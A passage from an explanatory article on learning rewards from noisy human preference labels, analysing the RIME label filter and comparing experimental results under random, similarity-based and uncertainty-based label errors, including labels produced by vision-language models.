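The filter measures how strongly a label contradicts the reward model by the label's loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's answer. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower cutoff and reverses those whose loss is above 6.9, where the model gave the answer less than one chance in a thousand. It leaves labels in between out of the model's updates.

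The lower cutoff changes during training:

cutoff = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. β falls from 3 to 1, which makes the filter stricter over time. If ρ is 0.2, s is 0.5 and β is 1, the cutoff is 2.2, and the model learns from any label it gives a probability of at least 11%.

Early in training, a reward model is too inaccurate to identify suspect labels. Cheng and colleagues therefore first train it to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the label filter a better starting point, and the agent keeps more of what it learned while exploring.

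The weakness of the filter on close pairs follows from the loss:

| Predicted return gap | Loss if the label agrees with the prediction | Loss if it contradicts the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 7.001 |

A label that contradicts the model's prediction has a higher loss than one that agrees with it, and the difference equals the predicted gap. With a cutoff of 2.2, the filter catches a wrong label at a predicted gap of 3 but misses one at a gap of 1 or 0. A lower cutoff would not solve this, because when the model predicts a tie, right and wrong labels have the same loss, so the filter must keep both or drop both.

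If labellers are guessing on similar pairs, letting these errors through does little harm because about as many correct labels get through too. But if labellers consistently make the same error, there may be nothing to offset it. The model may then learn the wrong order and become confident in it, after which the filter starts to reject correct labels.

### How well the filter works on random mistakes

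Cheng and colleagues mainly tested RIME with a teacher that reverses labels at random, regardless of how far apart the two clips are in reward. The table compares RIME with other protections against label errors, all added to PEBBLE, when 30% of labels are wrong. The results are returns for the walker and the four-legged robot, and success rates for the robot arm.

| Method | Walker | Four-legged robot | Pressing a button | Hammering |
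|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute error as the loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing treats every choice as 95% certain instead of 100%. It hardly helped, presumably because it applies equally to right and wrong labels. The absolute-error method replaces −ln P with 1 − P, which limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. The slope of this loss is P(1 − P), so a label has the most influence when the model predicts a tie (0.25) and much less when it predicts a reward gap of 3 (0.045). Like RIME, this method protects the model from wrong labels on pairs it predicts are far apart in reward, but not on pairs it predicts are close.

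More labels also help. When 30% of the labels were wrong, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's return on the walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate at pressing the button from 39% to 80%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on human labels. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged hopper being trained to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

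The errors were probably spread unevenly across the pairs. If every label had a 40% chance of being wrong, each would provide at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 only about 3 bits, which is very little for learning a backflip. If the students guessed on 80 pairs and judged the other 20 correctly, those 20 labels could provide up to 20 bits, as long as the model could identify them. Some of the disagreement may also reflect different ideas of a good backflip. The paper doesn't break the labels down by return gap.

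### The same number of errors in different places

Li and colleagues compared errors on similar pairs with random errors more directly. They reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated teacher's labels, using similarity noise, uncertainty noise or uniform noise, which picks labels at random. They measured similarity by how close two clips were in the raw numbers that describe states and actions. They trained agents with RIME on six tasks, with five runs per condition.

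The table shows the final returns on the three walking and running tasks:

| Task | Errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Similarity | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | Uncertainty | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Cheetah | Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Cheetah | Similarity | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
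| Cheetah | Uncertainty | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Four-legged robot | Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Four-legged robot | Similarity | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| Four-legged robot | Uncertainty | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

Li and colleagues say similarity noise is easier to handle than uniform noise because similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so confusing them does less harm. This fits their results for the walker but not most of the others. Across all six tasks and four noise levels, the average return was lower than under uniform noise in 18 of 24 comparisons for similarity noise and 19 of 24 for uncertainty noise. Individual comparisons mean little with five runs, but if errors on similar pairs were nearly harmless, returns should have been higher than under uniform noise in almost every comparison.

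However, these teachers make twice as many mistakes on close pairs as a person who guesses. When Li and colleagues reverse the labels on the closest 20% of pairs, the teacher gets all of those wrong. Someone who guessed on the same pairs would get half of them wrong, or 10% of all labels, and would have to guess on 40% of pairs to get 20% wrong. A teacher that is always wrong on close pairs resembles labellers who share a strong preference for the lower-return clip, not labellers who can't see the difference. Consistently wrong labels can erase differences that guessing would leave intact, as the example with clips A, B and C showed.

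Neither kind of noise depends on the true return gap. If a reward model has not yet been trained on many falls and predicts equal returns for a stride and a fall, uncertainty noise reverses a label that any person would get right. Li and colleagues also exclude ties because, they say, ties make no difference to training, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that ties can help.

A fairer test would compare a teacher that guesses whenever the true returns of two clips are close with one that makes the same number of mistakes on randomly chosen pairs. A third teacher could label the close pairs as ties, which would show how much of the harm comes from forcing a choice.

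### When the filter makes things worse

On the walking and running tasks, Li and colleagues also tested three methods that have no filter for wrong labels: PEBBLE, RUNE (which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree) and SURF (which adds labels generated by its own reward model). Similarity noise gave lower returns than uniform noise in 18 of 36 comparisons, and uncertainty noise did so in 21. So without a filter, errors on similar or uncertain pairs did about as much damage as the same number of random errors.

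RIME sometimes did much worse than the unfiltered methods. On the cheetah task with 30% uniform noise, it did about as well as PEBBLE, with a return of 473 compared with 466. With 30% uncertainty noise, RIME's return was 182, compared with 322 for PEBBLE and 413 for RUNE. When Li and colleagues combined similarity with uncertainty and reversed 40% of labels, RIME's return was almost zero, while PEBBLE's was 280.

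You would expect this if the filter kept the wrong labels and later rejected correct ones, but the paper doesn't report which labels the filter removed. The filter doesn't always hurt performance. On the four-legged robot with 10% uncertainty noise, RIME scored 460, PEBBLE 297, and the other two methods 226 each. Across all types and levels of noise, at least one other method beat RIME in 94% of conditions for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the four-legged robot.

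Results for the same method also vary between studies. With 30% uniform noise and 1,000 labels, RIME's return on the walker was 741 in its own paper but 363 in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This difference is larger than most of the differences between types of noise. On the four-legged robot, the two studies' returns were similar, at 301 and 313.

A more recent method, *TREND* (2025), trains three reward models that select clean labels for one another. According to Li and colleagues, it works with up to 40% wrong labels but also needs demonstrations of the task. If the models identify clean labels by their low loss, as is usual for methods of this type, TREND should have the same difficulty with close pairs as RIME. Demonstrations might help, because they show good behaviour without requiring anyone to compare two similar clips.

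### Mistakes by vision-language models

Li and colleagues also used teachers whose mistakes they did not design. They had vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, compare still images from two tasks. They used models of three sizes and discarded any pair for which the model declined to choose. For comparison, they trained other agents on labels with the same share of errors, placed at random.

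| Task and model | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, small model | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Balancing a pole, medium model | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Balancing a pole, large model | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Moving a football, small model | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Moving a football, medium model | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Moving a football, large model | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

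The small model's labels for the pole task were barely better than chance on average, yet the agent learned far more from them than from labels with as many random errors. Most of the mistakes were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. The model was presumably more reliable when one pole was upright and the other had fallen, and those labels were enough to teach the agent roughly what to do.

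This is the clearest evidence that mistakes on close pairs do little harm, but it comes from one easy task. The agents trained on the medium and large models' labels did worse than those trained on labels with random errors, and the researchers ran each of these larger models only once.

None of the agents solved the football task. Here too, Li and colleagues found that many mistakes involved similar images, but similar images did not always show nearly equal outcomes. In one example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and chose the other image. That mistake concerned the outcome the agent had to learn, whereas the two poles differed little in either appearance or reward.
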